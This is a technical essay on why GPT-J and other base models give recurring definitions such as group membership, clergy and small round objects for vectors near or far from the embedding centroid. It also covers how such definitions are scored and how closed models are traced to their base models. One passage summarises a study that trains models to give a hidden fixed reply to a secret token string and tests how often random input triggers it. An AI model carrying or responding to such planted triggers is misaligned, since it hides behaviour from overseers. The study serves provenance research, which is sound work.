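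Farther out, the wording of the prompt mattered less. With the dictionary prompt, small objects first appeared at a distance of 1.5, and the definitions became most varied from around 5, as before. They included priests, sharp instruments, places of refuge and a small nocturnal carnivore with a bushy tail. At 500, about half of the definitions described a member of some group or class, and at 10,000 more than three quarters did. The Oxford prompt gave much the same results, and Watkins could not tell its lists at 5,000 and 10,000 apart from those of the dictionary prompt. With all three wordings, the definitions went from stock phrases to variety and back, but the first stock phrase was not the same for all three.

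Percentages from 50 answers are coarse, since 5% means two or three answers. All three prompts also ask for a dictionary entry, which may favour old-fashioned subjects and phrases like "a small, usually round" object. A reader of the first post suggested putting the vector into a story instead, either as something a character sees and identifies or as the name of a character whose actions the model then describes. If royalty, holes and small round objects also appeared in the stories, the dictionary format could not be their only source.

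## Scoring definitions and comparing models

The definition experiments produce thousands of short texts, and the conclusions depend on how the experimenter sorts and counts them. For the charts in *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins read GPT-J's definitions, listed keywords for each theme he noticed, and counted the definitions at each radius that matched each list. The count takes seconds, and anyone with the same definitions and lists will get the same result, but that result is easy to misread.

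### Keyword themes

The non-membership theme is a subset of the group membership theme. Any definition containing "member" counts as group membership, and one containing "not a member" or "not members" also counts as non-membership. Both charts can therefore be close to their maximum at once, as they are near the centroid. The percentages in Watkins's later survey of the token zone add up like shares of a whole, so they are not comparable with the figures in these charts.

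Keywords can also match by accident. The list for wrongdoing includes " sin " with spaces around it, which suggests that the program looked for strings anywhere in the text, not for whole words. If so, "arrow" in the list for pointed things also matches "narrow", and "round" matches "ground". "Land" matches "England", so a definition about the Church of England would count as a landscape. Searching for whole words would prevent these matches, but other errors would remain. "A member of the cabbage family" would still count as group membership, and "a person who is not a Jew" would still be missed because it lacks the word "member".

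Watkins wrote the lists after reading the outputs, so they contain the words that occurred there, and a theme he overlooked has no chart. According to the post, the charts cover every theme seen more than five times in 6,000 definitions. The survey should have produced 11,200, so it is unclear whether he checked all of them for further themes. A repeat of the survey could avoid fitting the lists to the definitions being counted by using half of the definitions to write the lists and the other half for the counts. The lists should then stay the same for any other model.

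### Comparing a definition with a reference

In his noise experiments, Watkins compared new definitions with the one GPT-J gave before he added noise. He measured how many of the 100 new definitions matched the original exactly and how many tokens two definitions shared, on average, before they diverged. Because many definitions stayed on topic but used different words, he also chose a key string from the original and counted the definitions that contained it.

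GPT-J's definitions of " hatred" after increasing shifts show how these measures differ. The reference definition is "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility", and the table counts words instead of tokens for simplicity.

| New definition | Exact match | Shared opening words | Contains "feeling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility toward someone or something" | no | 7 | yes |
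| "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something" | no | 1 | yes |
| "a person who is not a member of a particular group" | no | 1 | no |

Exact match scores all three definitions as failures, although the first only adds a few words. The count of shared opening words is the same for the second and third. The key string "feeling" separates them, but it was a lucky choice, because "dislike" would have missed the second. The second definition is also circular, yet the key string gives it full credit. Watkins found the same pattern of decay with all three measures, but the measures are not independent, because an exact match also gets full marks on the other two.

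Shared opening words are an especially misleading measure of similarity when definitions use stock phrases. "A person who is a member of a group" and "a person who is not a member of a group" share their first four words but have opposite meanings. A sentence-embedding model turns each definition into one vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the definitions are. Such models can recognise paraphrases that share few words, but they often place a sentence near its negation, so they may not separate these two definitions either.

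Each of these scores needs a baseline. If 30% of the random points at some distance get the same stock phrase, and that phrase is also the reference, about 30% of unrelated points will match it exactly. The decay curve will then level off at about 30% instead of at zero.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing language models. Wu et al. gave two models the same 250 prompts and measured the overlap between their 20 highest-ranked next tokens, read off near the last layer. To correct for overlap that arises regardless of the prompt, they also measured the overlap between one model's tokens for a prompt and the other's for a different prompt, and subtracted it. The equivalent for definitions is to compare each new text with the reference of an unrelated point at the same distance.

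### Human coders and model judges

People can recognise a theme in any wording, but they also tend to find what they expect. Coders should therefore receive the definitions in random order, without the distance, the model's name or the original word. At least two people should label the same sample, so that their agreement can be measured. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

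where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

Language models can label thousands of definitions cheaply, and on simple categories they are sometimes about as consistent as people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled whether a chatbot's response broke a given rule. They agreed with a model judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The task in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) is closer to sorting definitions by theme, because the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, put open-ended text into one of five categories. It agreed with two human coders nearly as well as they agreed with each other. In another check of 200 responses, 6% of the stereotype labels differed, mostly in borderline cases.

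The same agreement rates would be weaker evidence of reliability for definitions. The *EUDAIMONIA* figures imply that coders would agree about 54% of the time by chance. Very close to GPT-J's centroid, one theme can make up 90% of the definitions, and two coders who labelled at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. An agreement rate of 86.7% would then give a kappa of only 0.26, so kappa should be calculated separately for each range of distances from the centroid.

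Other studies found lower agreement. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), the judge's decisions on whether short generated texts were valid matched human labels 80.9% of the time, and a second judge model agreed with the first only 73.4% of the time. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used a five-point scale and reports rank correlations between judge and human scores of 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was. The people in that study agreed even less with one another, so the scale was probably hard to apply. Asking a judge to identify a theme is therefore likely to work better than asking it to rate closeness to the original from 1 to 5.

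Model judges are known to be biased towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Definitions at different distances differ in length, so a bias towards longer ones could look like an effect of distance. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges from OpenAI and Google agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867 (a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters). Most of the remaining discrepancies came from leniency or superficial keyword matching, so a model judge can reproduce the fault it was meant to fix.

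Showing a judge the expected answer may also bias its scores. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges scored whether two database entries describe the same thing. When the prompt included the entries' labels, the judges' scores correlated well with human scores for pairs that did not match (0.779 to 0.867) but poorly for pairs that did (0.228 to 0.412). The labels may have swayed the judges, but the human coders also rated all the matching pairs high, and such a narrow spread lowers a correlation by itself. In the definition experiments, asking a judge what a text describes would be safer than asking whether it still describes broccoli.

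A judge that gives the same labels when run twice still needs to be checked against human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two locally run judges against nine people, whose ratings of 300 responses correlated at 0.967 on average. When people agree this closely, a judge that differs substantially from them is probably wrong, even if its own answers are stable.

### Sixteen base models

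*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (April 2024) is the widest comparison so far, covering GPT-J, two sizes of GPT-2, seven sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, four versions of OpenLLaMA, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. All are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Watkins sampled 50 random points at each distance. The appendix gives 15 distances per model, but a footnote lists 17 for GPT-J, from 0.01 to 10,000, so each model produced roughly 750 to 850 definitions.

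Group membership appeared in definitions from all sixteen models, and some form of "a state of being" in those from all but the smallest Pythia. Holes, small pieces of wood or metal and small areas of land also recurred in most of the models. Some definitions recurred word for word. "A person who is not a member of the Church of England" came up in ten models, and the same sentence with "the clergy" as the group came up in nine. The version with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which gave the post its title, came up in eight.

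Other themes were specific to one model. The Church of Scientology appeared 20 times in GPT-2 XL's definitions and never in any other model's. Only Pythia 6.9B's definitions often involved rivers and liquids. When a definition named a political party, it was nearly always a communist one, and Watkins saw no mention of US Democrats or Republicans.

The post gives many examples and the range of distances for each, but few counts. One exception is "the most important thing in the world", which made up 10 of OpenLLaMA 7B's 50 definitions at a distance of 0.25. For most themes, the evidence therefore shows that a model can produce them, but not how often.

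Far from the centroid, most models produced generic definitions about groups, as GPT-J did. Both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models instead produced nonsense and stray punctuation. The post also reports group membership "at all distances" in both GPT-2 sizes, which is inconsistent with this result. Overwriting a row of GPT-2's tied embedding matrix could have caused its nonsense output, but Pythia's embeddings are untied, so its output needs another explanation.

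### Putting distances on a common scale

Distances in the sixteen-model study are not directly comparable across models, because each model's cloud of token embeddings is a different size. The table shows where a distance of 1 from the centroid would fall in eight of the models, using the post's figures.

| Model | Mean token distance | Standard deviation | Distance 1 as a multiple of the mean | Distance 1 in standard deviations from the mean |
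|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.391 | 0.382 | 0.29 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.838 | 0.199 | 0.54 | −4.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.295 | 0.060 | 0.77 | −4.9 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 1.253 | 0.089 | 0.80 | −2.8 |
| GPT-J | 1.000 | 0.082 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.701 | 0.051 | 1.43 | +5.8 |
| StableLM 3B | 0.342 | 0.055 | 2.93 | +12.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.175 | 0.020 | 5.73 | +42.3 |

A distance of 1 is typical in GPT-J, deep inside the cloud of token embeddings in GPT-2 small, and far outside it in Mistral. Watkins adjusted his range of distances for models whose tokens don't cluster around 1, but still reported the raw values. For example, the sentence about the Latter-day Saints appeared at distances of 2 to 3.5 in GPT-2 small. That is 0.59 to 1.03 times the typical distance in that model, but would be well outside the cloud in GPT-J.

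There are at least three ways to rescale a radius $R$:

$$s = \frac{R}{\bar r}, \qquad z = \frac{R-\bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \theta \approx \arctan\frac{R}{\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token distances, and $\theta$ is the angle at the origin between the centroid and a random point at distance $R$ from it.

The simplest way to compare distances from the centroid across models is to divide them by the model's mean token distance. This puts the centroid at 0 and a typical token at 1 in every model, and it works at any distance. However, it doesn't account for how much token distances vary within each model. A point at 1.2 times the mean is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-J but 4.4 in Pythia 6.9B.

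The standard deviation takes that width into account, so it suits the question of how unusual a distance would be for a token. But it gives the centroid a different value in each model, −12.2 in GPT-J and −21.8 in Pythia 6.9B. It is also very sensitive to a few odd rows. The study's GPT-J figures cover 50,400 rows, which must include the 143 padding rows, and the mean distance is 1.0002. The average in *Mapping the semantic void* is 1.003. A gap of this size would appear if the padding rows lay at the centroid and the earlier average left them out. In that case, dropping them would reduce the standard deviation from 0.082 to about 0.062, although they are only 0.3% of the rows. That position would also support the guess that rows never used in training end up near GPT-J's centroid. The median and percentiles of the token distances would be a safer basis for a scale.

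The angle from the centroid's direction is closer to what a layer receives, because layer normalisation removes most of the information about length. It also differs between models in a way that the other scales don't show. GPT-J's centroid has a norm of 1.718, so an ordinary token lies about 30 degrees from the centroid's direction. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine of 0.27 that Luisto found between tokens implies an angle of about 59 degrees. At twice the mean distance, the angle is 49 degrees in GPT-J and 73 degrees in GPT-2 small. Two points with the same rescaled distance can therefore reach the first layer with quite different shares of the centroid.

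The angle has drawbacks too. GPT-2 adds a position vector before the first layer, which changes the angle. The angle also hardly changes far from the centroid. In GPT-J, it is 89.0 degrees at a distance of 100 and 89.99 degrees at 10,000, although the definitions at those two distances differ. No single scale is enough, so it is sensible to choose radii as multiples of each model's median token distance and also report the angles.

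### Missing themes and shared training text

With 50 samples per distance, half as many as in the GPT-J survey, a theme's absence is even weaker evidence that the model rarely produces it. A theme with a true rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^{50}$ chance of never appearing, which is still 5% when $p$ is 5.8%, so a theme missing from the samples at some distance could make up about 6% of the definitions the model would generate there.

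Small differences in how often a theme appears in two models' definitions may be due to chance. If a theme appears in 5 of 50 definitions from one model and none of 50 from another, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.056. With 6 against 0, the p-value falls below 0.05, but an experimenter who tests many themes and distances needs a larger gap.

Pooling all the distances has the opposite effect. With 750 definitions per model, a theme with an average rate of only 0.5% has a 98% chance of appearing at least once, so a theme can appear in most models and still be rare in all of them. The word-for-word repetition is stronger evidence, since few exact sentences would recur by chance. But under greedy decoding, two models will write the same sentence if they rank the same words first, even when those words have low probabilities. A reader of the April 2024 post suggested sampling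 at temperature 1, which picks words in proportion to their probabilities, to get a more representative set of definitions.

The sixteen models also overlap too much to count as sixteen independent tests. GPT-J and all seven Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. The two GPT-2 models share a different training set, and the four OpenLLaMA models come from one project.

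Wu and colleagues measured how much a shared training set matters. Different sizes of Pythia, trained on the same data but with no weights in common, had an average overlap of 0.48 between their sets of likely next tokens, or about 13 shared tokens out of 20. Pairs of models with no documented relationship had an average overlap of 0.22, or about 7 out of 20. Subtracting the overlap between answers to different prompts reduced these figures to 0.35 and 0.17. The Pythia figure comes from only three pairs of models, but a second set of Pythia models, trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, also gave 0.35 after the same subtraction.

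The effect also appeared across developers and designs. With scores taken at the output, the corrected overlap between Pythia and RWKV, a recurrent network trained on the Pile, was 0.43, as high as within Pythia. The overlap between Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, which another company trained on the Pile with a different tokenizer, was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. After 0.7% of training, the corrected overlap between two sizes of Pythia was already 0.25, although a correct answer was among the 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

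GPT-J and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, so their agreement is weak evidence that such definitions are universal. The sentences about churches and the clergy also appeared in GPT-2, OpenLLaMA and StableLM, so the Pile alone can't explain them, but all these models were trained largely on English web text. One reader gave the empty-string prompt to cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is a single output from one model. The most useful models to test next would be others trained on synthetic text or on other languages, to see whether their themes resemble GPT-J's as closely as Pythia's do.

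### Comparing closed models

Watkins could not insert vectors into GPT-3, because its weights are secret, so he asked two versions of it to define glitch tokens instead. Many of these tokens lie at unusual distances from the centroid in GPT-J, and he guessed that they might in GPT-3 too. *Mapping the semantic void* lists eleven of the answers, and ten describe a person, usually by a group the person does or doesn't belong to. GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" and " davidjl" as "a person who is not a Jew". It defined the exception, "inventoryQuantity", as a small, usually round ornament.

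The resemblance to GPT-J's definitions is striking, but the post gives no count of how many glitch tokens produced something else. The prompts for the eleven answers also differ slightly in their endings and quotation marks. Watkins did not report a comparison with invented words made of ordinary tokens, which GPT-3 might have defined in the same way. Individual answers may not have been repeatable, since Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-3's answers to many of these tokens varied even at temperature zero. GPT-3 was no longer available by the time the post's readers proposed further tests.

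We also can't tell from the answers where the tokens lay in GPT-3's embedding space. They could have been nearest to the centroid, as in GPT-J, or farthest from it, as in GPT-2 XL. The evidence is mixed even for GPT-2 small. Rumbelow and Watkins placed anomalous tokens nearest to the centroid in that model, but *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* describes "inventoryQuantity" as much farther out than average. In GPT-J, the same token is only 0.326 from the centroid.

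Glitch tokens can also help identify which base model an instruction-tuned model came from. Instruction-tuning data probably contains few or no glitch tokens, so the tuned model may keep its base model's odd reactions to them. In early 2023, an experimenter asked OpenAI's tuned models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". For each model, the experimenter picked a token that it strongly favoured in its reply and looked up the probability that five base models gave that token.

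| Tuned model | Favoured token | Its probability | Highest base model | Second-highest base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 12% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 390 |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% | 860 |
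| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% | 580 |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | 67% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | 23% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% | 1.3 |

Three of the matches are very strong, and the base model was already known for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The matches for ada and babbage are much weaker, but the experimenter accepted both. The experimenter found no match for text-davinci-001, although babbage leads by as much there as it does for text-babbage-001. The models' names make the accepted matches plausible, but a method for identifying models of unknown origin would need a threshold set in advance and a measured rate of false matches.

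Developers can also plant such a reaction on purpose. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) found under-trained tokens with a version of Land and Bartolo's method. They then trained four models of about seven billion parameters each to answer one random string of 11 to 15 of these tokens with another string of five. All four learned the pair. When they used tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, two models failed to learn it, perhaps because well-trained tokens already have strong associations. They also gave each trained model 500 random strings of tokens to see whether the secret answer could be triggered by accident. Two models never produced it, but Llama 2 did 5.6% of the time and Vicuna 2.8%. These tests show how easily a stranger could trigger the planted answer by guessing, not how often an unrelated model would give it.

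Tracing a model from its text is harder without a planted response. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the gap between text-based methods and methods that use the weights to the randomness of generated text. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models' responses change when the same query changes slightly. This method beat the similar methods it was tested against, but the paper still calls identification from text alone challenging.

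Access to next-token probabilities helps, but may not be enough to identify the exact base model. Wu and colleagues tried to trace five models to their base models. DeepSeek had made the five by training existing open models on output from its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the true base model ranked first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative from the same developer.

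## Why the definitions change with distance

Watkins took the sequence of themes as a possible clue to how GPT-J organises its concepts. In *Mapping the semantic void* he tentatively called it a "primitive ontology", arranged in shells around the centroid, but said he had no idea what it meant. His readers suggested more ordinary causes. Some pointed to layer normalisation. Others thought that the model was defining a word it had received no information about, or that greedy decoding turned vague guesses into oddly specific sentences. These explanations are compatible. For example, normalisation could explain where the definitions change, and decoding could explain why the same sentences recur.

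### What distance means after layer normalisation

For themes to depend on distance as such, GPT-J's layers would need some way to measure it, and layer normalisation leaves them only an indirect one. Write the inserted vector as $x = c + Ru$, where $c$ is the centroid, $R$ the distance and $u$ a random direction of length 1. GPT-J handles word order inside attention and adds no position vector, so the residual stream starts as exactly $x$. Since $u$ is nearly perpendicular to $c$, the cosine between $x$ and the centroid is

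$$\cos\varphi = \frac{1.718}{\sqrt{1.718^2+R^2}} .$$

Normalisation discards the length. Leaving aside the learned gain and bias, the first layer receives a vector of length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) \approx 64\,(\cos\varphi\;\hat c + \sin\varphi\;u),$$

where $\hat c$ is the centroid's direction.

| Distance $R$ | Angle to centroid | Centroid's share, $\cos\varphi$ | Random direction's share, $\sin\varphi$ | Norm of $x$ |
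|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3° | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 16° | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 30° | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 49° | 0.65 | 0.76 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 71° | 0.33 | 0.95 | 5.29 |
| 10 | 80° | 0.17 | 0.99 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 89° | 0.02 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 89.99° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 |

The squares of the two shares add up to 1. The vector turns by 77 degrees between distances of 0.1 and 10, but by less than 10 degrees between 10 and 22,026, a range that includes more than half of the radii in Watkins's survey.

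These angles are approximate because normalisation also subtracts the mean of the components and applies a separate gain to each one. If much of the centroid's length came from an offset shared by all its components, subtracting the mean would remove that offset and the true cosines would be lower. Anyone with the weights can avoid the approximation by computing the cosine after the first normalisation step instead of before it.

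At distances of 100 and 10,000, the first layer receives practically the same input, yet GPT-J's definitions differ. The difference has to come from the residual stream, which keeps the original length. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and steering the internals of language models, writes one layer's update as

$$x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\mathrm{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + h^l_{\mathrm{ffn}}(x^{l,\mathrm{mid}}),$$

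where the two $h$ terms are the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. GPT-J runs its two sublayers side by side instead of in sequence, but in both designs the stream at any depth is the original vector plus a sum of outputs. Each sublayer works from a normalised copy, so the size of its output hardly depends on $R$.

Let $S$ be the length of everything the layers have added by some depth, and suppose that it is roughly perpendicular to $x$. The next layer then receives those additions with a share of

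$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + S^2}} .$$

Watkins's posts don't report $S$ for GPT-J, but if it were 50, for example, this share would be 0.99 at $R = 5$, 0.71 at 50, 0.10 at 500 and 0.01 at 5,000. Whatever the value of $S$, at very large distances every layer must receive almost nothing except the original vector at that position. The experiment therefore mainly changes an angle up to a distance of about 10, and beyond that it mainly changes how far the input outweighs what the layers add to it.

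### Checking the angle against the experiments

The offset of a real token is also nearly perpendicular to the centroid, so the same formula applies to the ray through " broccoli". At the token, the embedding is 30 degrees from the centroid's direction, and the word's direction has a share of 0.50. GPT-J stopped describing a vegetable at a distance of about 0.526 from the centroid, where the angle is 17 degrees and the share is 0.29. The norm had fallen only from 1.98 to 1.80, so the smaller angle is the likely cause of the change in definition.

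Moving outwards from the token to the first sampled point, at 5.9, turns the vector by another 44 degrees but barely changes the definition, from a vegetable with a "green head" to one with a "large head". The definition switches from a vegetable to a person just past 145. By then the angle is 89.3 degrees, and it can grow by only another 0.7 however far the ray continues. Since the word was still defined as a vegetable after a turn of 44 degrees, the last fraction of a degree can hardly have caused the switch, so the outer limit must depend on the norm. If the outer limits depend mostly on how much GPT-J's layers add, it also makes sense that they are within a factor of two of one another for all ten words, from 118 to 227.

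The shares also explain why, in the noise experiments, GPT-J sometimes still recognised the word with noise of length 4.6, but almost never did once Watkins had brought the point back to the token's own distance. The table gives the shares for a typical token at distance 1, except in the row for the rays, which uses the measured limits.

| Vector | Word's share | Centroid's share | Does the definition fit the word? |
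|---|---|---|---|
| Token itself | 0.50 | 0.86 | yes |
| Inner limits on the ten rays | 0.26–0.35 | 0.94–0.96 | only just |
| Midpoint between two words | 0.27 each | 0.92 | often fits one of the two |
| Token plus noise of length 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.34 | sometimes |
| The same, returned to distance 1 | 0.11 | 0.86 | almost never |

Adding noise reduces the word's and the centroid's shares of the vector equally, so the ratio of word to centroid stays at 0.58, as in the token itself. Returning the point to distance 1 shrinks the word and the noise but not the centroid, and the ratio falls to 0.12. GPT-J seems to respond to the word's strength relative to the centroid, and not only to the word's share of the whole vector.

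Any one token's share of a random point is small at every distance. The point's direction has a cosine of about 0.07 with the offset of the closest of the 50,257 tokens, which gives that token a share of 0.03 at a distance of 1. The random direction's share grows with distance and reaches 0.95 to 0.99 at distances of 5 to 10, where the vector is probably still short enough for the layers' additions to matter. This would explain why the definitions were most varied there and not among the real tokens. One reader of *Mapping the semantic void* guessed instead that vectors at these distances resemble concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander", but nobody has tested that. The angle doesn't explain why the varied definitions describe holes, clergymen and small round objects.

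Sampling around the origin helps test whether angle produces the sequence of themes, because random points there have a cosine to the centroid of about zero at every radius. If angle is responsible, no sequence should appear, and none did. This is weak support, because points near the origin are also all about equally far from the centroid, so we would expect the same result if only distance mattered. Separating the two explanations would require a count of themes. Points 0.05 from the origin and points sampled 1.72 from the centroid are equally far from the centroid, but their cosines to it are about 0 and 0.71 respectively. Their definitions are similarly varied, which slightly favours distance, but Watkins gave no figures.

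The small constant $\epsilon$ in the normalisation formula also complicates results this close to the origin. At a distance of 0.05, the variance of the components is about $6\times10^{-7}$, well below the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, so the normalised vector is only about a quarter as long as it would be without $\epsilon$. At the origin, the output is just the learned bias.

### An oversized vector

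The calculation so far shows that a very long vector outweighs the layers' additions, but it doesn't explain why the result should be a definition about a member of a group. Drori had noticed that the same definition appears whichever token's offset is enlarged, and proposed a mechanism in a comment under *Mapping the semantic void II*.

In Drori's account, GPT-J needs two attention heads to define a word. (A head is one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer.) An early head at the word's position attends back to "definition" and adds a component to the stream at that position, which marks the word as the one being defined. A later head, at the end of the prompt, attends to whichever position has the mark and copies the word's information from it, which the model then uses to write the definition.

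The early head writes a mark of about the usual size even when the word's vector is enlarged, because attention weights can't exceed 1. When the model normalises the stream before the later head, the mark shrinks along with everything else except the word's own vector. No position then stands out to the later head, so little of the word's information reaches the end of the prompt, and GPT-J gives a generic definition. According to Drori, the same happens when the embedding is close to zero, since the model is then "trying to define a token that isn't there".

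The softmax in attention could make this failure fairly abrupt. Suppose the mark adds 10 to the score of the word's position and eight other positions score 0. The head then gives the word's position 99.96% of its attention. If the mark shrinks to half its share, the score falls to 5 and the attention to 95%. At a quarter of the share, the attention is 60%, and at a tenth it is 25%, not far above the 11% each position would get if all nine scored equally. A head could therefore keep working while the vector doubles in length several times, then fail within the next few doublings. This is consistent with GPT-J continuing to describe a vegetable over a long range of distances.

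Under Drori's mechanism, the similar definitions at the two ends of the ray have different causes. Near the centroid, the mark should be intact, but the vector contains too little of the word. Far out, the word's direction makes up almost all of the normalised vector, but it is hard to find. In both cases, the residual stream at the end of the prompt has a normal size, which may be why the output stays grammatical.

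Drori stressed that he had not checked any of this. Other additions would shrink as much as the mark, including what the early feed-forward networks contribute about the word's meaning. If later heads rely on that information and can't use the raw embedding, GPT-J would fail to recognize the word even if the mark were perfectly detectable.

The account also does not easily explain why some models failed to give generic definitions at large distances. Both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense there, although GPT-2 XL and Pythia 12B respond to an empty string with a fluent sentence about a person. Half-precision arithmetic could be responsible, since it overflows once the norm reaches 256. But Pythia 12B still described group members at a distance of 500, which is evidence against this explanation.

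### The empty-string prompt

Watkins at first thought layer normalisation was a plausible explanation, but changed his mind when he tried the definition prompt with nothing between the quotation marks. GPT-J still described a member of a group, even though the prompt contained no altered vector that could have an unusual length. In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* he concluded that this ruled out "any central significance of layer norm".

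The post lists greedy answers to the empty-string prompt for thirteen of its sixteen models, leaving out Pythia 70M, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral. All thirteen describe a person, and nearly all mention membership of something. For six of the thirteen, the post also gives the definition of the centroid:

| Model | Centroid | Empty string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | member of a group of people who are members of a group, and so on | member of the public or of a political party |
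| GPT-2 XL | not a member of a particular group or class | not a member of the clergy or of a religious order |
| GPT-J | member of a group | member of a group with a common characteristic |
| Pythia 160M | both a member and not a member of a political party | member of a group of people who are not members of the same group |
| Pythia 2.8B | a thing that is not a thing | not a member of the Latter-day Saints |
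| Pythia 12B | member of a group of people | not a member of the Latter-day Saints |

The themes match better than the wording does, except in Pythia 2.8B, where even the theme differs.

An acquaintance of Watkins had access to the base version of GPT-4, before any training to follow instructions. At temperature zero, it defined the empty string as "a person who is not a member of the clergy" for eleven different wordings of the prompt. Two other wordings, which cited Webster's Dictionary and "my dictionary", produced definitions about making a hole. At temperatures of 0.33 and 0.5, the definitions included small round pieces of metal, circular objects with a hole through them and people who are not Christians, Jews or Muslims. Watkins picked these examples from larger batches, and he reports that a handful in every hundred outputs were hole definitions. OpenAI has not released this model,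 so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The empty-string results refute the claim that GPT-J gives generic definitions only when a vector has an abnormal length. They don't refute Drori's account, which says that an oversized vector prevents the word's information from arriving. If that account is right, GPT-J should respond to an oversized vector as it does to the empty string, which contains no word. On the ray through " transistor", GPT-J's definition between 140 and 214 was a person in "a group of people who share a common characteristic or trait". GPT-J gave the same definition, word for word, for the empty string in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*.

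The empty string is, if anything, a bigger problem for the layered ontology. Group membership, clergymen and small round objects all appear even when there is no point in embedding space to define, so they look like the models' usual guesses about an unknown dictionary entry. Watkins himself wrote that GPT-4 "behaves like someone guessing the definition of a word they can't see or hear". Distance would then determine how much information about a word, or about a random direction, competes with those guesses.

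The empty string, however, carries some associations of its own. Watkins describes the prompt as eight ordinary tokens, which is correct only if the two quotation marks form a single token. That token has its own embedding and appears in the training text, often in computer code, where it stands for an empty string. One reader suspected that the membership definitions come from database queries, where an empty string can match every element or none. When the prompt to GPT-4 base already included "a person who is not a member of the Church" and used double quotation marks, over 30% of completions at temperature 0.5 named the Latter-day Saints, compared with none when it used single quotation marks.

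A cleaner control would keep the original prompt, put any vector between the quotation marks and block all other positions from attending to it. The model would then receive no information about the vector.

### Greedy decoding and the recurring sentences

Missing information explains a vague answer, but not one as specific as a sentence about the Latter-day Saints. A reader of *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* attributed this specificity to the low temperature. Greedy decoding chooses the most likely next word at each step, and these choices can produce a quite specific sentence. After "not a member of the", plausible next words include "Church" and "Communist". After "the Church of", there are few common names to choose from.

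Greedy decoding can distort the results by repeating an unlikely sentence. If a sentence requires ten choices and the model gives the chosen word a probability of 60% each time, the whole sentence has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, but greedy decoding produces it every time. Across 50 vectors with similar predictions, the same sentence could appear 50 times, while ordinary sampling would produce it less than once on average.

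The reader thought that the Latter-day Saints came up because the church has asked people since 2018 to use its full name. That can't be the reason in GPT-2, which produced the same sentence, because its training text contains no links from after 2017. The general argument doesn't depend on this detail, and GPT-4 base's completions of "the Church" support it. Almost all of those that didn't name the Latter-day Saints named the Church of England, another of the recurring groups.

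Some of the GPT-4 results came from temperatures above zero, so greedy decoding alone can't have produced the themes. But temperatures of 0.33 and 0.5 still favour the most likely words strongly. Temperature $T$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.33, they become about 89%, 11% and less than 1%. Watkins's posts don't report the test at temperature 1 that the same reader suggested.

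Another reader attributed the contradictory definitions, such as "a person who is not a person", to a combination of decoding and missing information. In this account, the model begins with a common pattern, a general noun followed by "that is not", which must be completed with something specific. Attention to the undefined word provides no information for this, so the model falls back on simpler tendencies, such as repeating a recent word that fits the grammar. If this explanation is right, blocking attention to the first "person" should lead the model to complete the sentence sensibly, for instance with "librarian". The repeated word should also become the leading candidate in an earlier layer than the last word of a real definition does.

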